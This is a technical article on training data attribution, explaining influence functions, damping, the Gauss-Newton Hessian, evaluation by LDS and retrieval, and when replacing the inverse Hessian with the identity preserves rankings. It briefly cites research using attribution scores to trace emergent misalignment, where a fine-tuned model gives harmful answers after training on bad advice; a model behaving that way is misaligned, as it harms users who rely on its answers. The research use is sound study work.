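# Gradient cosine as a substitute for influence functions: what setting the Hessian to the identity assumes and how well it works

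## Influence functions and the role of the inverse Hessian

Training data attribution traces a model's prediction, called the query, back to the training samples that shaped it. An attribution method scores every training sample for that query, and a good method gives the highest scores to the samples most responsible for it. For example, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi et al., 2026) used such scores to study emergent misalignment, the tendency of a language model to give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad material. The aim was to find which pieces of bad advice in the fine-tuning set contributed most to this behavior.

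Influence functions are a standard tool for estimating, without retraining, how a model's error on a query would change if a given training sample were removed. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique from robust statistics into modern machine learning. The formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix far too large to compute for a modern network. A common shortcut replaces that inverse with the identity matrix, which leaves only the dot product of the query's gradient and the training sample's gradient. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is used as the score.

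### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A network has $p$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as a vector $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the network predicts a sample $z$ with those parameters. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ training samples small:

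$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

The gradient of a sample, $g_z$, is the vector of the $p$ first derivatives of its loss. It points in the direction where that loss rises fastest, so a training step on the sample moves the parameters the opposite way.

The Hessian $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope in one parameter changes as another parameter changes. Since $H$ is symmetric, it has $p$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. A large eigenvalue means the average loss rises steeply on both sides of the minimum. An eigenvalue near zero means the parameters can change a lot in that direction with almost no effect on the average loss. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward, so the parameters are not at a minimum.

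The influence function is meant to estimate the leave-one-out effect, the change in the loss on a query $q$ after removing one training sample $z$ and retraining the model. This effect is $L(q,\theta^*_{-z})-L(q,\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ are the original trained parameters and $\theta^*_{-z}$ are the parameters after retraining without $z$. A positive value means that the model does worse on $q$ without $z$, so $z$ was helping. Measuring this directly for every sample in a dataset of $n$ samples requires retraining the model $n$ times.

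### The derivation

Influence functions replace the removal of a sample with a gradual change in its weight. The sample $z$ gets an extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective, and $\theta_\epsilon$ denotes the parameters that minimise the new objective $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The original model corresponds to $\epsilon=0$. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ is equivalent to removing the sample, because the extra term cancels its share of the average.

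At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every value of $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

The left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, and therefore its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+g_z=0$$

The first term comes from the chain rule, since the slope of $J$ changes only because the parameters move, and $H$ is the rate of that change. The second derivatives of the sample's own loss drop out because $\epsilon$ multiplies them. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

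$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g_z$$

One more use of the chain rule carries the shift over to the query. The query's loss changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient $g_q$ with the parameter shift, which is $-g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$. Multiplying by $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the estimate for removal:

$$L(q,\theta^*_{-z})-L(q,\theta^*)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$$

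The factor $1/n$ is the same for every sample, so it has no effect on the ranking and most authors drop it. The influence score is then

$$I(z,q)=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$$

With this sign, a positive score means that removing the sample would raise the query's loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it gives the effect of adding weight to a sample. The two versions contain the same information, since in a linear estimate, adding and removing weight have equal and opposite effects.

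The derivation rests on three assumptions. The trained parameters must minimise the average loss, so that its gradient there is zero. The Hessian must be invertible, which Koh and Liang ensure by assuming that the loss is strictly convex, with every eigenvalue of the Hessian positive. And the change must be small, because the estimate extrapolates linearly from $\epsilon=0$ to $\epsilon=-1/n$, while the true parameters may follow a curve. Regularised logistic regression fits these assumptions well. Koh and Liang trained such a model with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one misclassified test image, and retrained the model without each of them separately. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

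### What the inverse Hessian does

Written in terms of the eigenvectors $v_k$ of the Hessian and their eigenvalues $\mu_k$, the influence score is a sum over directions:

$$I(z,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_z\cdot v_k)}{\mu_k}$$

Each direction contributes to the influence score the product of the query's gradient and the training sample's gradient in that direction, divided by the curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, a steep one with eigenvalue 10 and a flat one with eigenvalue 0.1. A training sample whose gradient is 1 in both directions shifts the steep parameter by 0.1 and the flat one by 10. If the query's gradient is also 1 in both directions, a training sample with a gradient of 5 in the steep direction alone gets a score of 0.5, while one with a gradient of 1 in the flat direction alone gets a score of 10.

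This is because of the other training points. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring their "resistance." In a steep direction, moving the parameters greatly increases the loss on many other samples, so adding or removing a single sample barely shifts the parameters. In a flat direction, the same move hardly changes the loss on other samples, so the presence or absence of one sample determines where the parameters end up.

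Koh and Liang show what this correction does with a logistic regression that tells handwritten ones from sevens. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a seven came out as helpful for a test image of a seven, and every training image of a one came out as harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative either, and the labels alone determine the sign of the influence. When they included the inverse Hessian, many of the sevens were harmful. The model treated them as so different from the test image that training on them lowered the probability it assigned to the test image being a seven.

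### The size of the matrix

Koh and Liang state that forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. For a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the matrix has $10^{18}$ entries and would take up four million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Inverting it would take about $10^{27}$ operations, or about thirty years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second.

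Methods for large networks therefore do not build the matrix. The score needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient. Once a program has estimated that product, it can take the dot product with each training gradient, so the slow step happens once per query rather than once per training sample. Koh and Liang estimated the product with iterative solvers. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead used a layer-by-layer approximation called EK-FAC and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

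### Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

Besides being large, the Hessian of a neural network usually lacks the well-behaved inverse that influence functions assume. A network with more parameters than it needs has many equally good solutions, so the loss does not change in some directions. The Hessian's eigenvalues in those directions are zero, which means it cannot be inverted. Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and then some eigenvalues can be negative. Even when an eigenvalue is positive, dividing by it can let one poorly measured direction dominate the score if the eigenvalue is tiny.

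The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before the inversion, so that $H^{-1}$ becomes $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-parameter example, damping of 0.1 cuts the shift in the flat direction from 10 to 5 and leaves the shift in the steep direction almost unchanged. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, point out that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. It therefore changes the quantity that the formula estimates, in addition to serving as a numerical safeguard.

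A large enough constant would take care of negative eigenvalues as well, but most recent work removes them by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write the full matrix as a sum $H=G+R$. The Gauss-Newton part is

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^\top H_i^{\text{out}}J_i$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on sample $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The remainder $R$ contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Dropping $R$ treats the network as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. $R$ shrinks when the network predicts its training samples almost perfectly, but it can be large early in training.

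For the usual losses, which are convex in the network's outputs, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. Some eigenvalues can still be zero, so $G$ still needs damping to ensure it can be inverted. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, $G$ also equals the Fisher information matrix, which we can estimate from gradients on labels sampled from the model's predictions. In work on large networks, "influence function" nearly always means the damped version, $g_q^\top(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z$.

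Researchers disagree about how closely influence estimates match the leave-one-out effect in neural networks. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, using damping of 0.01, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. This was a fairly easy test, because they looked at the 100 training samples with the largest predicted effects and continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh. Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen samples from the training sets of five larger networks and retrained from the original initialisation. The rank correlations between the influence estimates and the actual effects were close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to 0.12.

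Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining to five sources. A network retrained from its starting point can settle in a different minimum. Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained parameters. If training stopped early, a retrained network also changes because it trains for longer, regardless of which sample is removed. These three sources accounted for most of the mismatch, while the linear approximation and the error in solving for the inverse Hessian added little. The influence estimates agreed well with the effect of removing a sample while keeping the network's parameters and its other predictions close to their original values, with linear correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. A poor match with leave-one-out retraining is therefore weak evidence that an estimate of the Hessian is bad, since much of the mismatch would remain even with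 a perfect estimate.

### Testing the scores

Because single-sample retraining is such a noisy yardstick, researchers now mostly retrain on large random portions of the data. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. The evaluator draws random subsets of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction of it such as half, trains a model on each subset and records its output on the query. For each subset the attribution method makes a prediction, which is the sum of the scores of the samples in it. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over many queries. Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. (With the sign convention above, a high sum predicts a low loss, so the loss enters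 with its sign flipped.)

Summing the scores is natural for influence functions, since a linear estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Summing can also work for real networks. *Datamodels* (Ilyas et al., 2022) fitted one weight per training image to the outputs of many retrained image classifiers, and the sums of those weights predicted the average outputs of networks trained on fresh subsets almost perfectly. At least in that setting, then, a low LDS can't be blamed on the summing alone.

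Computing the LDS takes a lot of retraining. Hong and colleagues trained 5,000 networks for each setting they examined (100 subsets with 50 random seeds each), on a dataset of only 1,797 small images. Using fewer seeds biases the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that randomness in retraining pulls the measured correlation towards zero, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+r/R}$ for ordinary linear correlation, where $r$ is the ratio of training noise to signal and $R$ is the number of seeds per subset. The paper estimates $r$ at 3.43 on the image dataset CIFAR-10, so the customary five seeds shrink the correlation by about 23%. On a language task where $r$ is 0.19, five seeds shrink it by about 2%. An LDS of 0.3 in one paper and 0.4 in another may therefore differ only because the papers used different numbers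 of seeds, but two methods scored against the same retrained models remain comparable.

A rank correlation also does not measure whether predictions are the right size. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that any transformation that preserves the order of the predictions leaves the correlation unchanged. A method whose predictions are all ten times too large gets the same LDS as one whose predictions are exactly right.

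Retrieval tests don't use subsets. They check whether the samples known to have taught the model something rank near the top. Sindlinger and colleagues pick out the sentences in a corpus that show a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then train one model with those sentences and one without. They keep the queries that only the model trained with them gets right, and check whether the relevant sentences rank near the top. Precision@k is the share of the k top-ranked samples that are true sources. For example, if four of the top ten sentences contain the fact, precision@10 is 0.4. When the number of true sources, N, is known, recall@N is the share of them that rank in the top N.

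A retrieval test depends on a person's idea of what a source is, and the model may have learned from something else. For the sentence "the boy hurt himself", a training sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" counts as a miss because it contains no reflexive pronoun, yet Sindlinger and colleagues regard it as plausible support. Retrieval also ignores everything below the cut-off, whereas the LDS adds up the scores of half the dataset, so thousands of small scores can affect it more than the top ten.

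The remaining kind of test uses the scores for a practical task. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam-classification training set of 4,147 emails, then ranked each email by its influence on its own loss, $g_z^\top H^{-1}g_z$. Checking the emails in that order uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking them by highest loss or at random. The score only has to separate good samples from bad ones here, which it can do without predicting any particular output. Park and colleagues warn that such results may depend too much on the details of the task to carry over to other settings.

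Selecting training data is a more direct use of influence scores. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to a set of test questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the advice barely changed the misaligned share. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

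A further experiment compared the influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, on an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, against 91.7% for the influence scores. Yet filtering by the influence scores changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

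## What replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity assumes

The identity substitution takes the Hessian out of the influence score and leaves the gradient dot product. Written in terms of the Hessian's eigenvectors $v_k$, it is

$$g_q^\top g_z=\sum_{k=1}^{p}(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_z\cdot v_k)$$

This is the influence score's sum without the division by the curvature $\mu_k$. Sindlinger and colleagues describe their GradSim method as setting the Hessian to the identity. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) call the same dot product IP, for inner product, in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*.

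Two derivations of the gradient dot product start from the influence function. One assumes that the curvature is the same in every direction, and the other adds so much damping that the curvature becomes negligible. A third starts from a single training step and involves no Hessian. All three give the same formula but estimate different quantities.

### Equal curvature and heavy damping

If the loss curves equally in every direction around the trained parameters, all eigenvalues of the Hessian equal the same positive number $c$, so $H=cI$. The influence score is then the gradient dot product divided by $c$. The constant doesn't have to be 1, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. The dot product therefore estimates the leave-one-out effect, as the influence function does, but with an unknown scale.

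Heavy damping needs no such assumption about the shape of the loss. When $\lambda$ is larger than every eigenvalue, the damped inverse is a series:

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{H}{\lambda}+\frac{H^2}{\lambda^2}-\dots\right)$$

If $\lambda$ is a hundred times the largest eigenvalue, the terms after the first are negligible, and the direction of highest curvature gets 99% of the weight of one with no curvature. Yang and colleagues also note that a large $\lambda$ brings the inverse close to the identity.

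Damping penalises any move away from the trained parameters equally in every direction, and at this strength the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss on the other training samples. Removing $z$ therefore shifts the parameters by only $g_z/(n\lambda)$, along the sample's own gradient. The dot product here thus estimates the effect of removing a sample when the parameters can barely move.

Both derivations also assume that training reached a minimum. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) derives the influence formula for a model that may not have reached one. This formula has an extra term for the shift that further training on the unchanged dataset would cause. Earlier work omits this term on the grounds that it is small when the model is close to a minimum.

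### A single training step

Plain gradient descent on a sample $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_z$. For a small step, the change in the query's loss is the dot product of its gradient with that movement:

$$L(q,\theta-\eta g_z)-L(q,\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_q^\top g_z$$

A positive dot product means that one more training step on $z$ would lower the query's loss. This holds even if the parameters are not at a minimum, but it describes the effect of a training step, not of removing $z$ and retraining.

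Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, used this idea to define how similar two inputs look to a network. They wanted to know how much the output for one input, $x'$, changes after a step that changes the output for another input, $x$, by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Writing $f$ for the output, the step is $\varepsilon\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, and it changes the output for $x'$ by

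$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

They use gradients of the output, not of the loss. Their labels were noisy, and they argue that in that case the loss gradients left at the end of training point in random directions, because these gradients reflect label errors that the network could not fit.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, applied the single-step argument to the loss and followed it through a whole training run. Their method, TracIn, credits a training sample with the drop in the query's loss at every step that used it. If each step uses one sample, the credits of all samples add up exactly to the total drop in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. In practice TracIn uses the first-order estimate of each drop and evaluates the gradients only at $k$ checkpoints,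 which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,g_q(\theta_i)^\top g_z(\theta_i)$$

The first-order estimate is good for small steps. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, its correlation with the actual changes in loss at each step was 0.978, over 100 test images.

The dot product at the final parameters keeps only one term of TracIn's sum, and probably not the best one. On the digit classifier, scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step record better than scores from the last checkpoint. Garima and colleagues attribute this to small gradients late in training, when the loss has flattened. Yang and colleagues prefer to use only the final model, because scores from different checkpoints can have opposite signs and cancel.

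The influence measured from the training steps on a sample can differ from the effect of removing it. Garima and colleagues give the example of a training set that contains several copies of one sample. Deleting one copy probably changes nothing, since the model can learn the same thing from the others, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero. Yet the steps on those copies may have produced much of the drop in the query's loss. They count this difference in TracIn's favour, but if the purpose is to predict the effect of removing one document from the training set, near zero is the right answer.

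The single-step derivation also depends on the optimiser. The plain dot product gives the effect of a step of plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. The effect of an Adam step on the query is a weighted dot product, and Garima and colleagues note that the formula has to change for optimisers of this kind.

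### When both scores give the same ranking

For a fixed query, each score is the dot product of the training gradient with a fixed vector. That vector is $g_q$ for the identity substitution and $H^{-1}g_q$ for the influence function. Two such scores rank every possible set of training gradients alike only if the two vectors point the same way, so that $H^{-1}g_q=a\,g_q$ for some positive number $a$. Multiplying both sides by $H$ and dividing by $a$ gives

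$$Hg_q=\frac{1}{a}\,g_q$$

Replacing $H^{-1}$ with the identity preserves the ranking of every possible set of samples only if the query's gradient $g_q$ is an eigenvector of the Hessian $H$ with a positive eigenvalue. Otherwise, some vector $d$ has a positive dot product with $g_q$ and a negative one with $H^{-1}g_q$, so the two methods rank two samples whose gradients differ by $d$ in opposite orders. Damping hardly changes this condition, because $H+\lambda I$ has the same eigenvectors as $H$ and only the eigenvalue plus $\lambda$ has to be positive. For the rankings to agree on every query as well, every nonzero vector must be an eigenvector, which happens only when all the eigenvalues are equal.

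A real training set is finite, so agreement can require much less. The two scores only have to rank the samples in that set in the same order, and they disagree on a pair only when the difference between its two gradients has dot products of opposite sign with $g_q$ and $H^{-1}g_q$. If these differences pointed in random directions, the share of pairs in the wrong order would be the angle between $g_q$ and $H^{-1}g_q$ divided by 180 degrees. When every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, that angle is below 90 degrees, so fewer than half of such pairs would be in the wrong order. Real gradients are far from random, and they may all lie in directions with similar curvature. Someone who wants only the ten most influential samples also doesn't need the rest in the correct order.

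Yang and colleagues found a case where the two rankings agree. They trained a logistic regression on 150 points in two clusters, with the labels of 10 points flipped, and used the summed gradient of 100 test points as the query. The dot products and the influence scores were almost perfectly correlated and ranked the samples in the same order. However, a logistic regression on points in a plane has only a few parameters, so its curvature can differ across only a few directions.

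### An example with two parameters

Consider a model with two parameters and the Hessian

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The loss is a hundred times as curved in the first parameter as in the second. The query's gradient is $(3,1)$, sample A's is $(3,0)$, and sample B's is $(0,2)$.

| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 9 | 2 | A |
| Influence, no damping | 0.09 | 2 | B |
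| Influence, damping 10 | 0.082 | 0.182 | B |
| Influence, damping 50 | 0.060 | 0.039 | A |

A has the larger dot product with the query because their gradients line up well. But removing A would hardly move the steep first parameter, while removing B would move the flat second one a long way. With damping, A's score is $9/(100+\lambda)$ and B's is $2/(1+\lambda)$. The scores are equal at $\lambda=191/7$, or about 27.3, and above that value A scores higher, as it does with the dot product. For this pair, damping can therefore reverse the order even when $\lambda$ is well below the largest eigenvalue.

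The angle between $g_q$ and $H^{-1}g_q$ is about 70 degrees here, so the two scores would order about 39% of pairs of training examples differently if the difference between the two gradients in each pair points in a random direction.

The sign of the score can change too. A sample with the gradient $(1,-1)$ has a dot product of 2 with the query's gradient but an influence of −0.97. The sample looks helpful if judged by the dot product, but the influence function predicts that removing it would lower the query's loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the dot product may miss the exact influence value, but they call it a reliable guide to whether a sample is beneficial or detrimental. This example and Koh and Liang's comparison of handwritten ones and sevens show that the dot product can get the sign wrong. Yang and colleagues also warn that it can fail on a model that has not trained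 long enough, because the query's gradient may then be noisy or unstable.

The example also connects the single training step with removal. Suppose we delete a sample and continue gradient descent from the trained parameters, on a loss that is exactly quadratic. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the parameters have moved, in a direction with curvature $\mu$, by the sample's gradient in that direction times

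$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^T}{\mu}$$

and the constant factor $1/n$. After one step this equals $\eta$ in every direction, so the effect on the query is proportional to the dot product. After many steps it approaches $1/\mu$, as in the influence function. With a step size of 0.005, deleting A has the larger effect on the query for the first nine steps, and from the tenth step on deleting B does. The dot product gives the right order if retraining stops almost at once, and the influence function gives the right order if it runs to the end.

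### Dependence on the scale of the parameters

Suppose a programmer stores the first parameter multiplied by ten and divides by ten wherever the model uses it. The model computes the same function, but the gradients in the first parameter shrink tenfold and the curvature shrinks a hundredfold, from 100 to 1, so the Hessian is now the identity. The query's gradient becomes $(0.3,1)$, A's becomes $(0.3,0)$ and B's stays at $(0,2)$. The new dot products are 0.09 and 2, the same as the original influence scores, and B now comes first.

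The influence score stays the same under any change of this kind. If the new parameters are $\theta'=T\theta$ for an invertible matrix $T$, then $g'=T^{-\top}g$ and $H'=T^{-\top}HT^{-1}$, and the factors of $T$ cancel:

$$g_q'^\top H'^{-1}g_z'=g_q^\top H^{-1}g_z$$

Nothing cancels them in the dot product, so the shortcut, unlike the full score, depends on how the parameters are scaled. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients does not remove this dependence. In the example, the cosines also change order, from 0.95 for A and 0.32 for B to 0.29 for A and 0.96 for B. The damped influence score also depends somewhat on the scaling, because the programmer's change leaves the added constant $\lambda$ as it was. This dependence is slight in directions where the curvature is far larger than $\lambda$ in both versions.

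The scale is arguably not arbitrary in the single-step derivation, because the optimiser worked with one particular set of parameters and a gradient step in other units would have been a different step. That argument is reasonable for describing training steps, but it doesn't help predict the effect of removing a training example. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients would make their similarity measure independent of the parameterisation. A natural gradient is a gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so for cross-entropy loss it brings back the Gauss-Newton Hessian that the shortcut left out.

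Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow such rescaling. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, considers two weight matrices in each attention head that affect the output only through their product. Multiplying the first by $c$ and dividing the second by $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the gradient of the first by $c$ and multiplies the gradient of the second by $c$. If the two matrices contribute $a$ and $b$ to a gradient dot product before the rescaling, they contribute $a/c^2$ and $bc^2$ after it. With a large enough $c$, the second matrix alone can determine the ranking of the training samples.

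Kim tested how rescaling affects rankings of attention heads by gradient size, not attribution scores. In 66 tests on text classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one in three. Kim rescaled those matrices deliberately, whereas the matrices in eight publicly available models were already slightly out of balance, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would have balanced them. Balancing would change a contribution to the dot product by at most about 43%, because the contribution changes with the square of the factor. That could reorder samples with similar scores but would rarely reverse a large difference. Some model compression methods rescale adjacent layers on purpose, which can produce larger changes.

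### The curvature of real networks

Multiplying the damped influence score by $\lambda$ does not affect the ranking, and it makes the comparison with the dot product easy to see:

$$\lambda\,g_q^\top(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_z=\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\lambda}{\mu_k+\lambda}(g_q\cdot v_k)(g_z\cdot v_k)$$

The weight $\lambda/(\mu_k+\lambda)$ is close to 1 where the curvature $\mu_k$ is far below the damping $\lambda$, one half where the two are equal, and close to 0 where the curvature is far above the damping. The dot product gives every direction a weight of 1, so the two scores can differ only through directions whose curvature is not negligible compared with the damping.

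*Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) estimates the mean and largest eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton Hessian for two image classifiers and three language models then in common use. It uses these estimates to set up LiSSA, an iterative solver for the inverse Hessian. The last column below gives the weight of the steepest direction at a damping of 5, the value used in the paper's examples.

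| Network | Parameters | Mean eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Weight of steepest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 270 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 470 | 0.011 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 780 | 0.006 |
| Llama 1 | 7 billion | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,600 | 0.003 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 8.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,600 | 0.0009 |

For OPT, the largest eigenvalue is more than 80 million times the mean. None of these networks has close to equal curvature in all directions. A damping value far above the largest eigenvalue would have to be at least tens of thousands.

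Very few directions are steep, however. OPT's eigenvalues add up to about 12,000, so at most about 2,400 of the 1.3 billion can be larger than 5. These few directions can still make the identity a poor approximation, because gradients are not spread evenly over the directions. For these networks, the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the average of $gg^\top$ over gradients on labels sampled from the model's predictions. The average squared component of such a gradient along $v_k$ is therefore $\mu_k$, which is largest in the steepest directions.

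Averaging the eigenvalues in proportion to these shares gives the curvature that matters for a typical gradient:

$$\frac{\sum_k\mu_k^2}{\sum_k\mu_k}$$

Based on Klochkov and Liu's estimates, this average is roughly 700 for OPT, 350 for Llama 1 and 1,100 for Mistral. These figures apply to gradients on sampled labels, not on the actual text, but all of them are far above 5. A large part of the gradient lies in a few steep directions, and the damped influence score almost removes that part while the dot product keeps it in full.

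Klochkov and Liu suggested that the steep directions may represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, and the flat ones more specific content. To explore this, they took ten historical or scientific facts, each stated in an original sentence and a paraphrase. One pair described the founding of the United Nations in 1945. For all pairs among the 20 sentences, they computed the cosine between the gradients in OPT 1.3B, first without the Hessian and then with the damped inverse Hessian (damping of 5) placed between the gradients.

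Unrelated sentences generally had a higher similarity by the plain cosine than by the version with the Hessian. With the Hessian, sentences were consistently more similar to their paraphrases than to unrelated sentences. This fits the idea that most sentences share something in the steep directions, but it does not show that they share sentence structure there. The experiment used only one small model and one damping value, and it involved no retraining, so it is not evidence about which score better predicts the effect of removing a sample.

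The same work compares the inverse Hessian with TF-IDF, a weighting scheme that search engines used long before neural language models. TF-IDF multiplies the frequency of a word in a document by a factor that grows as the word becomes rarer in the whole collection. Klochkov and Liu took the simplest possible language model, which ignores word order and gives each word $t$ a fixed probability $p_t$. For documents $d_1$ and $d_2$ of equal length, with hardly any damping, the influence score is, up to constants,

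$$\sum_t\frac{\mathrm{TF}(t,d_1)\,\mathrm{TF}(t,d_2)}{p_t}$$

where TF is the share of the document's words that are $t$. When words are rare, this is approximately a form of TF-IDF similarity, with a square root in place of the usual logarithm.

In this model, the gradient measures how much more or less often each word appears in the document than on average. The dot product gives an excess of the word "the" the same weight as an equally large excess of a rare name. If "the" has a probability of 0.05 and the name has a probability of 0.00001, the influence function gives the name 5,000 times as much weight. A transformer is far more complicated, but this exactly solvable case shows how the inverse Hessian reduces the weight of common words.

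### The case for nearly equal curvature

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, argue that the identity is a reasonable substitute for the inverse Hessian in large models. They study uncertainty, meaning how much a prediction would vary among the parameter settings that are plausible given the training data. To first order, this variance is $g^\top\Sigma g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted probability and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the plausible parameters. A standard estimate of $\Sigma$ is the inverse Hessian. Assuming instead that $\Sigma$ is isotropic, meaning proportional to the identity, makes the variance proportional to the squared length of $g$.

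One of their arguments is that developers rarely release a language model's training data, so outsiders have to estimate the Hessian from other text, which can distort the result. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort newsgroup posts by topic. They estimated the Hessian of its last layer from posts in one subject area at a time and compared the resulting uncertainty rankings with those from a reference Hessian estimated from the pooled areas. The rankings from the identity had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the reference rankings, while those from the single-area estimates had correlations between 0.920 and 0.962.

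This argument is weak for attribution, which needs the training data anyway to compute a gradient for every sample. With a representative sample from all the areas, the correlation was 0.984, slightly higher than with the identity. The setup also partly explains the high correlation for the identity. The layer had 15,380 parameters and each area contributed only 200 posts, so the reference Hessian had no curvature in most directions, and the damping of 1 determined the result there.

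Grünefeld and colleagues also argue from the Hessian's spectrum that the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity. Large networks have a few large eigenvalues and a vast number near zero, so damping dominates in most directions. But attribution depends on how much of the gradients lies in the remaining directions, and the estimates for OPT, Llama 1 and Mistral suggest that it is a lot. At most, the argument shows that the dot product resembles a heavily damped influence score. It doesn't show whether that score predicts the effect of removing a sample.

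Grünefeld and colleagues cite *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that damping swamps the Hessian in language models. The study compared the gradient dot product with influence scores from LiSSA on two 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices. The results were usually almost identical. On a task of matching sentences to training sentences with the same emotion, the accuracy for Llama 2 was 26.7% with the dot product and 27.2% with LiSSA. The gap was larger in a search for harmful samples that made up a quarter of the training set, with 29.2% for the dot product and 40.8% for LiSSA.

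Such agreement could come from heavy damping or from stopping LiSSA before it converges. LiSSA starts from the gradient and applies the curvature gradually, so its early iterates are close to multiples of the gradient. Similar results therefore do not establish that the curvature is nearly equal in all directions. The results also cover only the small set of parameters that LoRA trains, whose Hessian may have a different spectrum from the full network's.

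Another argument concerns weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers routinely use in training. Grünefeld and colleagues point out that it corresponds to an isotropic prior, which determines the plausible range of the parameters where the data barely constrain them. Like damping, the penalty adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, but the constant is usually small. In their experiment, DistilBERT's weight decay was 0.01, far too little to even out eigenvalues that range from near zero to several hundred.

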